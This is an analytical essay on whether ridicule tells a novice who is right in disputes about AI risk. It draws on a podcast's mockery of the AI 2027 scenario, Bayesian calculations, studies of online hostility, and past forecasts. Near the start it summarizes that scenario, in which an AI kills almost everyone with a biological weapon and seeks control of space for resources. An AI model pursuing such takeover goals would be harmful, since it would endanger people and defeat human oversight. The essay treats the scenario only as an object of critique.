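Shaftesbury's rule about false wit suggests judging ridicule by taking the jokes seriously and seeing what criticism remains. The podcast's episode on *AI 2027* is a good case because listeners can compare its jokes with the document.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research and so help to build even better systems. In one ending, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the developers slow down and keep control. The scenario's website invites readers to "debate and counter this scenario" and promises prizes for the best alternatives.

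In *AGI*, an episode recorded less than three weeks after the scenario appeared, Bender and Hanna (2025) turn down the invitation to debate. Hanna imitates it as "debate me, bro" and asks why she should debate people whose every assumption is absurd. Bender answers, "we're gonna ridicule them, is what we're gonna do."

The scenario says GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and that OpenBrain's new data centers could train a model with 10²⁸. Hanna calls this science fiction. She asks whether Microsoft and other companies aren't already scaling back their data centers, and says she doesn't think she sees any sources.

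Her question about Microsoft gives a real reason to doubt the forecast, which would fail if companies stopped building, but they didn't stop. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* compares the planned $725 billion with $410 billion the year before, though not all of the money goes to AI. Her remark about sources was a mistake, since a note in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues refers readers to a separate forecast of computing power. She would have had a better joke if she had checked the numbers, because the scenario says that 10²⁸ is a thousand times GPT-4's figure of 2 × 10²⁵, when it is 500 times that figure.

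Another note tells readers who doubt that AI understands anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". Bender objects that this tries to get around the fact that language models are "synthetic text extruding machines". She says it matters a great deal whether people read the output credulously or know that it is synthetic.

This is also a reason, but like her argument about meaning, it leaves open what the systems can do, which the scenario depends on. Bender could have built a stronger objection from her point about credulous readers. If OpenBrain's staff accepted bad research from their AI, some of the progress in the story would not be real.

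In the scenario, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. Hanna studies protest, and this passage annoys her more than any other. She says that people demonstrate about their jobs and the economy rather than about AI as such, and that 10,000 isn't many for Washington, where protests against the Iraq War reached 300,000. Someone in the live audience notes that the word "union" never appears in the scenario.

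A listener learns more from this joke than from the other three, because it draws on what Hanna knows. It also bears on the case for catastrophe, which depends on companies and governments failing to prevent it. A forecast that leaves out organized labor may underestimate the forces that could stop a company like OpenBrain. Hanna doesn't take the point that far, and concludes that the authors don't know how politics works.

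In the ending where humanity dies, the AI accepts a delay in colonizing space because it would lose only "a tiny sliver of the light cone" by waiting a few years. Both hosts find the phrase hilarious when Hanna reads it out. Bender explains it as a longtermist idea about the part of space and time that humanity inhabits, and Hanna gives up trying to define it. Their ridicule rests partly on a misunderstanding, because "light cone" is an ordinary physics term for the region that light from a given event can reach.

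Bender then makes a better point. She finds it suspicious that the authors imagine a superhuman intelligence that reaches the same conclusions they do, a concern worth raising with any forecaster. A note in the scenario briefly explains that the AI wants space for its resources, and proponents generally argue that more resources would help with almost any goal. Hanna reads the note aloud and replies that colonization is the only thing these people know, which doesn't refute the explanation.

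Bender correctly identifies AI that speeds up AI research as central to the story. Her most relevant objection to it takes only a few sentences. She complains that the authors treat a computer science degree as if it taught only the syntax of programming languages, not testing or algorithm design. An AI that writes code well might therefore still be a poor engineer. The authors would need evidence to answer this objection, but a novice who heard only the laughter would have missed it.

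The hosts also tell listeners to "always read the footnotes", but they didn't always do so themselves. Besides overlooking the note on computing power, Hanna infers from the credits that an AI model wrote part of the authors' forecast of when such systems will arrive. The credit was to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

The scenario's wealth of detail was a fairer target for ridicule. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the authors admits that vague statements are more likely to be true, but defends detailed stories as a way to think through specific possibilities. If a story needs ten independent things to happen, each with a probability of 80 percent, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. The authors never claimed that every detail would come true. They call their task impossible, and they later explained in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely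 year for artificial general intelligence, with median estimates somewhat later. A joke about the exact size of an imaginary protest could remind readers how much of the story is guesswork, but it would count only against this story, not against the many others that could end as badly.

### The case for stigma

Bender ends the episode by saying that anyone who claims to do serious AI research should be "shunning these people hard". That same year, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the public should shun the AI researchers themselves. Miller believes companies building artificial general intelligence are risking human extinction. In an online discussion among people who share that fear, he called for moral stigma against everyone who leads, funds, defends or works in the industry. He wanted proponents to call such people evil and ostracize them, and later offer a way back to those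 who spoke out against their former employers.

Unlike ridicule, stigma presents its targets as wicked rather than silly, but Miller's reasoning partly resembles Levy's. He thinks people convey something by being polite. Parents who believed someone was about to kill their children would not discuss it courteously, he argues, so people who warn of extinction but stay on friendly terms with AI developers seem not to believe their own warning. He also credits stigma with helping to end slavery and restrict landmines, and doubts that officials would enforce a ban on something they didn't consider wrong.

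Several people in the discussion objected, including some who considered the work an atrocity. One distinguished calling someone's work evil from calling the person evil, which closes off conversation and makes it harder for the person to change their mind gradually. Another pointed out that such an accusation is hard to take back if it proves mistaken. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann did not make him want to talk to the people who made them.

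The most practical objection was that stigma forces bystanders to choose a side, and they tend to choose a respected majority over a small group that calls it evil. Miller replied that surveys already show widespread worry about AI, so proponents are not a small group. Even if he is right, people can worry about a technology without regarding the engineers who build it as criminals.

A novice can take someone's willingness to condemn friends and colleagues as some evidence of sincerity, because it puts those relationships at risk. But it is little evidence that the person's belief is correct, since people have sincerely ostracized their neighbors over witchcraft.

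### Telling deserved ridicule from undeserved

If some ridicule is deserved, a novice needs to know which. But an expert laughing at a foolish claim sounds just like one laughing at a sound claim they haven't understood. In the *AI 2027* episode, the hosts sound equally amused by the protest, which Hanna knows a great deal about, and by the light cone, a term neither of them knows. Ridicule is supposed to help novices, but they are the most likely to be misled by it because they can't check the claims themselves.

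The defenders' best answer is that ridicule can come with the means of checking it. Bender and Hanna read long passages aloud and name their source, so anyone can open *AI 2027* and compare. Their book has endnotes, and readers can use Bender's questions about inputs and outputs to reach their own verdict. A novice can get a fair idea of how careful a critic is by looking up two or three jokes. Finding the note about computing power, or learning what a light cone is, takes no knowledge of computer science.

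Defenders of ridicule can add that it is meant only to remove confidence that a claim gained from its presentation, such as the mathematical look of "p(doom)", and not to prove the claim false. A novice who was impressed by the notation and then laughs at it should end up as unsure as they were before seeing it. This is a good defense of mocking the notation. But many listeners will go further and conclude that the danger isn't real, and Bender and Hanna encourage them to. *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, states flatly that AI is not going to kill us all.

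### Laughing at outsiders

The other objection is about what a habit of ridicule does to a group. In his 2020 article *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways people can lose contact with other opinions. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear them, and hearing them may be enough to burst the bubble. People in an echo chamber do hear them but have learned to distrust whoever holds them, so exposure to the other side doesn't help much. If a leader has warned that outsiders will attack the group with lies, criticism from outside makes the leader look wiser.

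People can learn this kind of distrust from ridicule even when nobody intends to teach it. Bender and Hanna say *AI 2027* was written by "TESCREALists" and make fun of their fondness for probabilities. After that, listeners see each number and footnote in the scenario as confirmation of that description. The "debate me, bro" joke similarly leads listeners to take an invitation to disagree as a sign of arrogance. Miller's proposal carries the same danger for proponents, because a movement that regards every AI developer as evil will find it hard to learn from one who has found a mistake in its argument.

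Defenders can reply that distrust is often justified, as when medical schools teach students not to rely on homeopaths. Distrust should rest on reasons that members can examine, and it should change if the outsiders turn out to be right. The podcast also sends its audience to the opponents' own words, which an echo chamber has little reason to do. A listener who follows the advice about footnotes may come back with a correction.

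Shaftesbury gives them a further but conditional answer. He defended joking among friends who know each other well and can joke back, where a bad joke is soon answered with a better one. Hanna comes close to this when she calls the *AI 2027* authors nerds and then admits that she and Bender are nerds too. But the authors weren't there to reply, and the hosts had already turned down the debate where the authors could have done so.

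## The view that ridicule says little about who is right

According to the third view of ridicule, it should change a novice's mind very little, whether by making them distrust the mockers or side with them. People mock for many reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments, so they do it almost as readily when their case is strong as when it is weak.

### Rude people can be right

In *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, Davis (2023) retells physicist Richard Feynman's story about Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb. Niels Bohr, who already had a Nobel Prize, asked to see the little-known Feynman before a meeting with the senior physicists. They argued for two hours, and Feynman told him that one proposal had a "damn fool idea in it". Bohr's son later explained that Feynman was the only one there who would tell his father when an idea was crazy.

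Davis concludes that politeness often hides information, so people who try to reason honestly will sometimes be rude. But Bohr wanted Feynman's judgment of the physics, and a more tactful physicist could have given him the same one. *Lack of Social Grace Is a Lack of Skill* (2025), a reply to Davis, describes how its author once asked somebody "why do you care about something boring like horses?" and learned nothing more by being rude. These two anecdotes show that a person can be rude without having good judgment, or have good judgment without being rude, but they can't show how often the two go together.

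Rejecting a conclusion because somebody argued for it badly is also a mistake, which logicians call the fallacy fallacy. In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people can get a question wrong in countless ways, so nobody can find the truth just by reversing other people's errors. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* quotes his example of flying saucers. He argues that the many embarrassing people who believe in them are evidence against aliens only if there would be fewer such people in a world where aliens existed. Likewise, a proponent who cites *The Terminator* as proof that AI will kill everyone hasn't given a novice any reason to think it won't.

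Bad arguments count against a claim when its best defenders have nothing better, because someone would probably have found a good argument by then if the claim were true.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. By Bayes' theorem,

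odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose a novice thinks a speaker is equally likely to have a strong case or a weak one. Suppose also that 40 percent of speakers with strong cases ridicule their opponents, compared with 60 percent of those with weak cases. These rates, like those in the calculations that follow, are assumptions rather than measurements. Ridicule then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, in favor of a strong case, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:3. Among 1,000 speakers, 200 of the 500 with strong cases and 300 of the 500 with weak cases use ridicule. Since 200 of these 500 have strong cases, hearing ridicule lowers the chance that the speaker has a strong case from 50 to 40 percent.

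The joke has even less effect on the chance that the speaker is right, because a speaker with a weak case may still be right. Suppose speakers with strong cases are right 70 percent of the time and speakers with weak cases 40 percent of the time. If the joke lowers the chance that the speaker has a strong case from 50 to 40 percent, the chance that the speaker is right falls from 55 percent (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) to 52 percent (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4). If the speaker's opponent also makes jokes, as people on both sides of the AI dispute do, the two shifts largely cancel.

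### Other reasons for mocking

The more ridicule depends on things other than the strength of a person's case, such as temperament, the closer its likelihood ratio comes to 1. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries about their behavior in discussions of social issues, including how often they had ridiculed someone for their views or actions. People who were hostile online were usually hostile in person too. Each additional standard deviation of offline hostility was associated with 0.77 standard deviations more hostility online. People who would take great risks for money, power or prestige also tended to be more hostile, though this association was weaker (0.32). The survey relied on self-reports and can't establish causes, but it suggests that some people are hostile wherever they argue.

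A novice can learn almost nothing about who is right from the jokes of a habitual mocker. If someone mocks opponents 90 percent of the time when their own case is strong and 95 percent of the time when it is weak, ridicule is only about 1.06 times as likely with a weak case. If a more courteous person does so 5 percent of the time with a strong case and 15 percent of the time with a weak one, ridicule is three times as likely with a weak case. Ridicule from someone who rarely uses it therefore deserves more attention than ridicule from an account that posts it daily.

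Hostile people aren't especially ignorant either. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) matched users' survey answers to their posts from 2019 to 2021. More hostile users tended to be more interested in politics and to know more facts about it. Factual knowledge doesn't guarantee good arguments, and the study measured political hostility in general, not ridicule. Still, the result makes it harder to treat rudeness as a sign that someone hasn't followed the subject.

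Talking about opponents also attracts attention on social media. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed more than 2.7 million posts by politicians and news media on Facebook and Twitter. Posts about the opposing political side got more shares than posts about the author's own side. References to opponents had 4.8 times as large an effect on sharing as negative language did. A post can mention opponents without mocking them, but anyone who wants an audience has a reason to attack the other side, whether or not they have a good argument against it.

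News can also set off hostility. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on American Twitter during 2020. Divisive events also drew in users who weren't otherwise inclined to be hostile. Coxon's resignation may have had the same effect. Neither camp's arguments got much worse overnight, so a sudden rise in mockery is better evidence of increased attention than of one side lacking arguments.

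### Screening off

A novice who hears ridicule may also see a reply, and then has to weigh the two together. Yudkowsky considers a similar problem in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), where he imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener should at first trust the geologist far more. Then both present full, equally good technical cases, and their references check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist now has at most a minor advantage. His reputation mattered because it suggested that he had good evidence, and the listener can now examine that evidence directly.

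One piece of evidence screens off another if knowing the first makes the second uninformative. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. While it is running, there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. In the same way, if the truth of a claim affects what experts believe only through the arguments for it, then

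P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

Yudkowsky doesn't think authority ever becomes completely irrelevant. An experienced person is more likely to know about counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument can take intuition that comes only with decades of work. He would give the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more credence than himself on probability theory, even if they said exactly the same thing. But he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". The principle is convenient for Yudkowsky, who has no degree, but the mathematics behind it is standard.

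The principle applies to manners as well as authority, since a listener who can check an argument doesn't need to guess its quality from the speaker's rudeness. Davis relies on it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* (2023), which concerns an attack on Yudkowsky by the blogger Omnizoid. Omnizoid's post, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, began with personal criticism and only later argued about consciousness and decision theory. Yudkowsky objected that putting personal attacks before the arguments broke a basic rule of epistemic conduct, meaning conduct that helps people reach true beliefs.

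Davis agreed that arguments should usually come first, but only as writing advice. He argued that the rules of good reasoning don't prescribe any rhetorical style, and that a speaker's character matters only when it is the subject under discussion, as it was in Omnizoid's post. He also pointed to a 2007 post that Yudkowsky opened with an attack on the biologist Stephen Jay Gould.

One commenter on Omnizoid's post, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, judged its claims separately from its tone. The commenter found some of the philosophy not quite right but none of it egregiously wrong, and agreed that Yudkowsky was far too confident on each topic. A novice can't separate claims from tone in this way. One of Davis's readers defended using tone as evidence, because a writer who attacks the person first on the page may have judged the person first in their thinking too. That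 would matter most for the parts of an argument that readers can't check.

### Ridicule with and without a reply

Suppose that 70 percent of speakers with strong cases give a substantive reply, and 20 percent of speakers with weak cases do. A reply then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If ridicule and replies are independent given the strength of the case, the novice can multiply the two ratios:

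1 × 2/3 × 3.5 = 7/3.

Odds of 7:3 are a probability of 70 percent. In the group of 1,000 speakers, 140 of the 200 mockers with strong cases also reply, as do 60 of the 300 with weak cases, so 140 of the 200 who do both have a strong case. The same method gives the chance of a strong case for every combination:

| | Substantive reply | No substantive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | 70% | 20% |
| No ridicule | 84% | 36% |

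On these assumptions, a mocker who replies is almost twice as likely to have a strong case as a courteous speaker who doesn't.

If ridicule is connected with the strength of a case only through whether the speaker replies, then the reply screens off the ridicule. The novice should ignore the joke and use only the reply, which gives 3.5/4.5, or about 78 percent. The assumed rates allow for this. Suppose that 28 percent of speakers who reply also ridicule, and 68 percent of speakers who don't reply do, however strong their case is. The overall rates of ridicule are still 40 percent for strong cases and 60 percent for weak ones. Ridicule would then be informative only to someone who didn't yet know whether the speaker had replied.

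Yudkowsky's reasoning supports 78 percent for a listener who can evaluate the whole reply. A novice can see only that a reply exists, and rudeness might still be a sign of faults the novice can't detect, so something between 70 and 78 percent seems more reasonable for a novice. The exact figure matters much less than finding out whether there is a reply at all.

### The worst of a hundred posts

Novices rarely see a random sample of what a person or camp writes. Often they see a screenshot posted by a critic who went looking for the other side's worst remarks. Suppose each post has a 2 percent chance of mocking somebody if its author has a strong case and a 4 percent chance if the author has a weak one. If a novice picks one post at random and it mocks somebody, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of a weak case. For a novice who started at even odds, the chance of a strong case falls to 33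 percent.

If a critic searches 100 posts and shows the novice a mocking one, the novice learns only that there was at least one to find. Treating the posts as independent, the probability of that is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.867 if the case is strong, and

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.983 if it is weak.

The ratio is only about 1.13, and the chance of a strong case falls from 50 to 47 percent. The post may be identical in both situations. When a camp's members post thousands of times a day, a critic can always find an example. A search of 1,000 posts would almost certainly turn one up either way, so the ratio would be practically 1.

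A novice can learn more from the same 100 posts by reading them all and counting the mocking ones. Four would favor a weak case by about 2.2 to 1, two would favor a strong case by about 1.9 to 1, and none would favor a strong case by nearly 8 to 1.

*Social Media Content of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Groups and Pages on Facebook*, a study of online information about a lung disease, shows the same effect in real data. Only 5 percent of the posts contained potentially harmful information, but 35 percent of the groups and pages had at least one such post. A reader who judged each group by its worst post would think harmful information was much more common than would a reader who read posts at random.

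Hostile people's posts also make up a disproportionate share of what novices read, even when no critic is choosing the posts. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen estimated that a user 1.5 standard deviations above average in hostility posted about 900 times and had about 370 followers, compared with about 420 posts and 220 followers for an average user. If every follower saw every post, the hostile user's posts would get about 3.6 times as many views. They caution that the figures indicate potential reach, not influence, but a novice who judges a camp by its posts in a feed will probably think its members ruder than they are.

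Being mocked doesn't prove someone right either. Bloggers sometimes take idiotic comments from opponents as proof that their own ideas have merit. In a LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun: Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, one participant answered that a poorly punctuated death threat "is not a badge of honor", since such things happen to people who write on the internet.

### Misjudged replies and lasting silence

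These calculations depend on novices being able to recognize a substantive reply. A reader who commented on "Argument Screens Off Authority" many years later doubted that they can, arguing that audiences tend to think they understand technical arguments when they don't, and that popular cranks exploit this.

Suppose that every speaker gives some kind of answer, and that a novice mistakes half of the empty answers for substantive ones. Then 85 percent of speakers with strong cases will seem to have given a substantive answer, and so will 60 percent of speakers with weak cases. An answer that seems substantive therefore raises the chance that the speaker has a strong case from 50 percent to only 59 percent, instead of 78. If the speaker also ridicules the opponent, and the two signs are independent, the chance is 49 percent, almost the same as the initial 50.

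A novice can learn more from a lasting refusal to answer than from an insult, as Anderson's criterion implies. At the assumed rates, one insult multiplies the odds of a weak case by 1.5, and one failure to reply multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Three independent insults would multiply the odds by about 3.4. Three independent failures to answer separate objections would multiply them by about 19, leaving only a 5 percent chance of a strong case. In practice, the true ratios would be lower because neither set would be fully independent. A bad temper can explain all three insults, and a person too busy to answer one critic is probably too busy to answer the others.

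Even a long silence may reveal little if other people can answer. Davis had argued that anyone who wants to enforce Yudkowsky's rule about personal attacks should be able to explain how following it leads to truer beliefs. The blogger Max H, in *Actually, "Personal Attacks After Object-Level Arguments"* (2023), replied that a missing explanation is often "pretty weak evidence" that none exists, and offered one himself. He suggested that many readers stop before the end of an article, and that an attack at the top can influence them without their noticing. He admitted that he had no experiments to support this, but it gave Davis an answer from someone other than Yudkowsky.

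Another reader of Max H's post worried about people who invent rules of conduct and then use violations as an excuse not to answer criticism. A critic's rudeness can be a good reason to end a conversation, and nobody has time to answer every critic, but a serious objection still needs an answer from someone who shares the criticized view.

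## Evidence on whether weak arguments and ridicule go together

The three views of ridicule imply different predictions about who uses it more. If ridicule is a warning sign, people with weak cases should use it more often than people with strong ones. If it mostly falls on absurd claims, those who use it should usually have the stronger case. If it is weak evidence of who is right, both groups should use it at about the same rate. Several studies of online arguments come close to testing these predictions, but most of them measure something other than who was right.

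### Personal attacks on Reddit

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Moderators delete hostile comments, but Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues recovered them with Reddit's help for *Before Name-calling* (2018). Moderators had marked 3,866 (about 0.2 percent) of the roughly 2 million posts in the study as personal attacks.

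The attack was the last comment in 48.6 percent of the threads with a single attack. Habernal and colleagues note that this fits the popular belief that people turn to insults when they run out of arguments. But about two thirds of the attackers had written nothing in the thread before, so they can't have run out of arguments there. A thread might also stop after an insult because the target leaves or a moderator steps in.

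The researchers then compared opening posts that had drawn an attack but no delta with posts that had drawn a delta but no attack, 1,800 in all. Online workers rated how controversial each post was and how reasonable it was to argue about. The attacked posts were more controversial (1.23 against 1.06 on average) but not less reasonable (1.20 against 1.11, a difference the researchers considered weak). This is only weak evidence against the idea that people mainly attack absurd claims, because the workers were judging whether a topic was worth debating, not whether the poster was right. The researchers' example of a "quite stupid" post was the opinion that burritos are better than sandwiches.

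They also trained neural networks to read three consecutive comments between two people and predict whether the next one would be an attack or would earn a delta. The best network was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its cues included sarcasm, direct orders, accusations of fallacious reasoning and complaints about missing evidence. People who have no evidence may lash out when asked for it, which could support the view that ridicule is a warning sign, but people who repeatedly ask for evidence and get none may also lose patience. The study doesn't separate the two cases. Ridicule and sarcasm made up only 6.5 percent of the insulting passages that the researchers classified, compared with 31.3 percent for vulgar insults.

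### Disputes between Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia editors argue about articles on public talk pages, and disputes they can't settle go to mediation. De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos (2022), in *How to disagree well*, had a professional annotator label 3,865 comments from 213 disputes, about half of which had gone to mediation. The labels included an extended version of Graham's ranking, from 0 for insults to 7 for refuting the central point. Disputes with a higher average level were less likely to end in mediation, but the correlation was weak (−0.19).

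The comments are more useful to a novice than the outcomes. The annotator found only 65 insults but 575 attacks on the credibility of a person or an argument. In 119 cases the attack came with a counterargument, which was more common than an attack on its own. Many editors both argued and sneered. Of the 535 people who commented more than once, 167 never dropped below level 4 and only 18 never rose above level 3. The median gap between a person's highest and lowest comment was four levels.

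De Kock and colleagues also found that half of the Wikipedia disputes with personal attacks recovered, meaning that somebody later offered at least a counterargument and nobody made another personal attack. The recovery rate was 59 percent for disputes that the editors resolved themselves and 44 percent for those that went to mediation. Wikipedia is unusually polite, though, and a single annotator labeled nearly all the comments.

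These studies measure what triggers attacks, how disputes escalate and what persuades people, but not who is right. Mediation shows that editors failed to agree, and a delta shows that somebody was persuaded, but either can happen whether a claim is true or false. One of the disputes was about whether the article on fenugreek should call the plant "a herb" or "an herb", which depends on the variety of English the article uses, not on any fact about fenugreek.

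Most newer work has the same limit. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024) examined 38,041 replies to hateful posts and found that replies with more question marks and more words like "I" and "you" tended to precede less civil conversations. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) again studied Wikipedia disputes to predict which would escalate. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) found that the odds of politicians being uncivil were about twice the average when they discussed democracy, but less than a third of the average when they discussed technology and the media. A topic can therefore make people ruder without making their arguments worse.

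### Rudeness and accuracy

A few studies compare rudeness with the quality of what people say. In *Online and uncivil?* (2014), Coe, Kenski and Rains studied comments on a newspaper's website and found that uncivil commenters were no less likely than civil ones to support their claims with evidence. *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024) found more direct personal attacks in Twitter replies than in Reddit comments, but it also found justification in more of the Twitter posts (64 percent) than the Reddit ones (30 percent). The two sites differ in many other ways, so this shows only that attacks and reasons can both be common on the same site.

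The most useful evidence on accuracy comes from an argument in which one side was clearly wrong. Wood and Douglas (2013), in *What about building 7?*, collected 2,174 comments from four news sites where readers argued about whether a conspiracy within the government or some other hidden group was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. They rated each comment's hostility from 1 to 5. Defenders of the conventional account averaged 2.08 and believers in a conspiracy averaged 1.44, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The better-supported side was therefore ruder, but it also gave support for its own position more often, in 56 percent of its comments compared with 31 percent of the other side's. One commenter joked about a tinfoil hat and then pointed out that thousands of conspirators would have had to keep silent for almost ten years.

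Wood and Douglas suggest that the defenders were ruder because they belonged to a majority that was trying to make a minority conform. Wood and Douglas left out comments that contained only insults, ridicule or threats, so their result applies to hostility that accompanies an argument. Counting the excluded comments might have changed the result.

Research on misinformation points the other way, but the effect is small. *Misinformation and harmful language are interconnected, rather than distinct, challenges* found that tweets linking to lower-quality news sites contained more harmful language, with a standardized coefficient of −0.102 on site quality. If that figure is treated as a correlation between two normally distributed quantities, and the tweets are split in half by quality and by harshness, about 53 percent of the lower-quality tweets would fall in the harsher half, compared with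 47 percent of the higher-quality ones. A novice would therefore learn little about a tweet's quality from its harshness, since the likelihood ratio is only about 1.13 (0.53/0.47). *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* likewise found that the accounts that spread the most unreliable material were only 0.12 standard deviations more toxic than other accounts. Among those superspreaders, the worst were not noticeably ruder than the rest.

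The largest difference in these studies contradicts the idea that people with weak cases are ruder, and the differences that support it are small. None of the studies is about AI, where neither side can yet claim to have been shown right, as one side can about September 11.

### Ridiculed ideas that turned out right

Some people instead count ridicule almost as a point in an idea's favor, because experts once laughed at ideas that everyone now accepts. A favorite example is continental drift. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He cited the matching coastlines of Africa and South America and fossils of the same land animals and plants on both sides of the ocean. Many geologists scoffed, and as late as 1944 the American geologist Bailey Willis published an article whose title called the theory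 "ein Märchen", German for a fairy tale. In the 1960s, surveys of the ocean floor showed that new crust forms at underwater ridges and spreads outward, and most geologists soon accepted that the continents move.

Wegener's critics offered arguments as well as ridicule. He had suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents along. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak, though he was wrong to reject continental drift. Around 1930, the geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better explanation, that heat inside the Earth causes slow currents in the rock beneath the continents and carries them along. Few of the critics took it up. A novice who followed Anderson's advice to look for unanswered replies would have learned more from the critics' failure to respond to Holmes than from their ridicule of Wegener.

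Cold fusion, by contrast, was ridiculed and never confirmed. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a jar of water at room temperature. Within weeks, physicists were mocking them. At a conference that May, Steven Koonin of Caltech blamed the claim on their "incompetence and perhaps delusion." Physicists also joked about the "dead graduate student problem": if fusion had produced as much heat as the chemists reported, the radiation should have killed anyone in the laboratory. This joke contained a real objection, and careful attempts to repeat the experiment failed. A team funded by Google later tried again and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect.

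Lists of people who were ridiculed and later proved right are a biased sample, because people remember a ridiculed idea mainly if it succeeds. Such lists usually include Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, and leave out cold fusion. In his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, the astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that people laughed at Bozo the Clown as well as at Columbus and the Wright brothers.

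Suppose experts ridiculed 1,000 ideas, 20 of which were correct. If writers remember 18 of the correct ideas but only 10 of the 980 wrong ones, 64 percent of the ridiculed ideas in their books will be correct, although the true share is 2 percent. To judge whether ridicule is a sign that an idea is wrong, a novice would need to compare that 2 percent with the share of correct ideas among those nobody ridiculed.

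Wegener's case is therefore no reason to welcome mockery, either for proponents or for skeptics who see themselves as lonely critics of an industry's hype.

### Six forecasts by people who mocked

Forecasts about AI allow a more direct comparison, because events have settled some of them. To be included here, a forecast had to concern what AI would be able to do, be settled by October 2026, and come from someone who has publicly mocked people on the other side of an argument about AI. The six below come from six different people, three from each camp.

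Three come from proponents:

- In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, AI could match them on some narrow tasks, but hospitals still needed people to do the job. The five-year forecast was wrong.
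- Elon Musk wrote in 2017 that Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited". In July 2020, he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. By July 2025 the best systems could compete with the world's strongest school-age mathematicians, but they still made mistakes on everyday office work that few employees would make. He was wrong.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky ridiculed rival forecasters in a 2021 essay made up largely of imaginary dialogues. Early in 2022, he gave AI a better than 16 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. It reached a gold-medal score that July. He had given it twice the chance that Paul Christiano, a fellow proponent, did, but 16 percent is still a forecast that it probably wouldn't happen.

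The other three come from skeptics:

- The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2017 that claims about robots soon taking half of all jobs were "ludicrous". In January 2018, he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened one to the public in San Francisco in 2024, so he was wrong.
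- Yann LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". On a podcast in January 2022, he had said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that not even "GPT-5000" would manage it. By 2023, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.
- Gary Marcus greeted the release of GPT-5 in 2025 with a headline calling it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In January of that year, he predicted that nobody would achieve artificial general intelligence in 2025. By any common definition, he was right.

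The skeptics have one correct forecast out of three, and the proponents have none or one, depending on whether Yudkowsky's counts as correct. A common way to score a probability is to square the difference between it and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Yudkowsky's 16 percent scores (1 − 0.16)², or 0.71, which is better than the 0.85 for Christiano's 8 percent but worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored.

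Small changes to the list reverse the result. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who accused pundits of "willful blindness", predicted in 2024 that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. If he replaces Musk, the proponents can reasonably claim one correct forecast, or two if Yudkowsky's also counts. Marcus has other worries about AI and signed the 2023 call for a pause, so he arguably isn't a skeptic. Without him, the skeptics have none right out of two. On the other hand, Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for guidance, and someone who thinks a truly driverless car wouldn't need this help could say that Brooks's forecast is still open. With Marcus back on the list, the skeptics would then have one right out of two.

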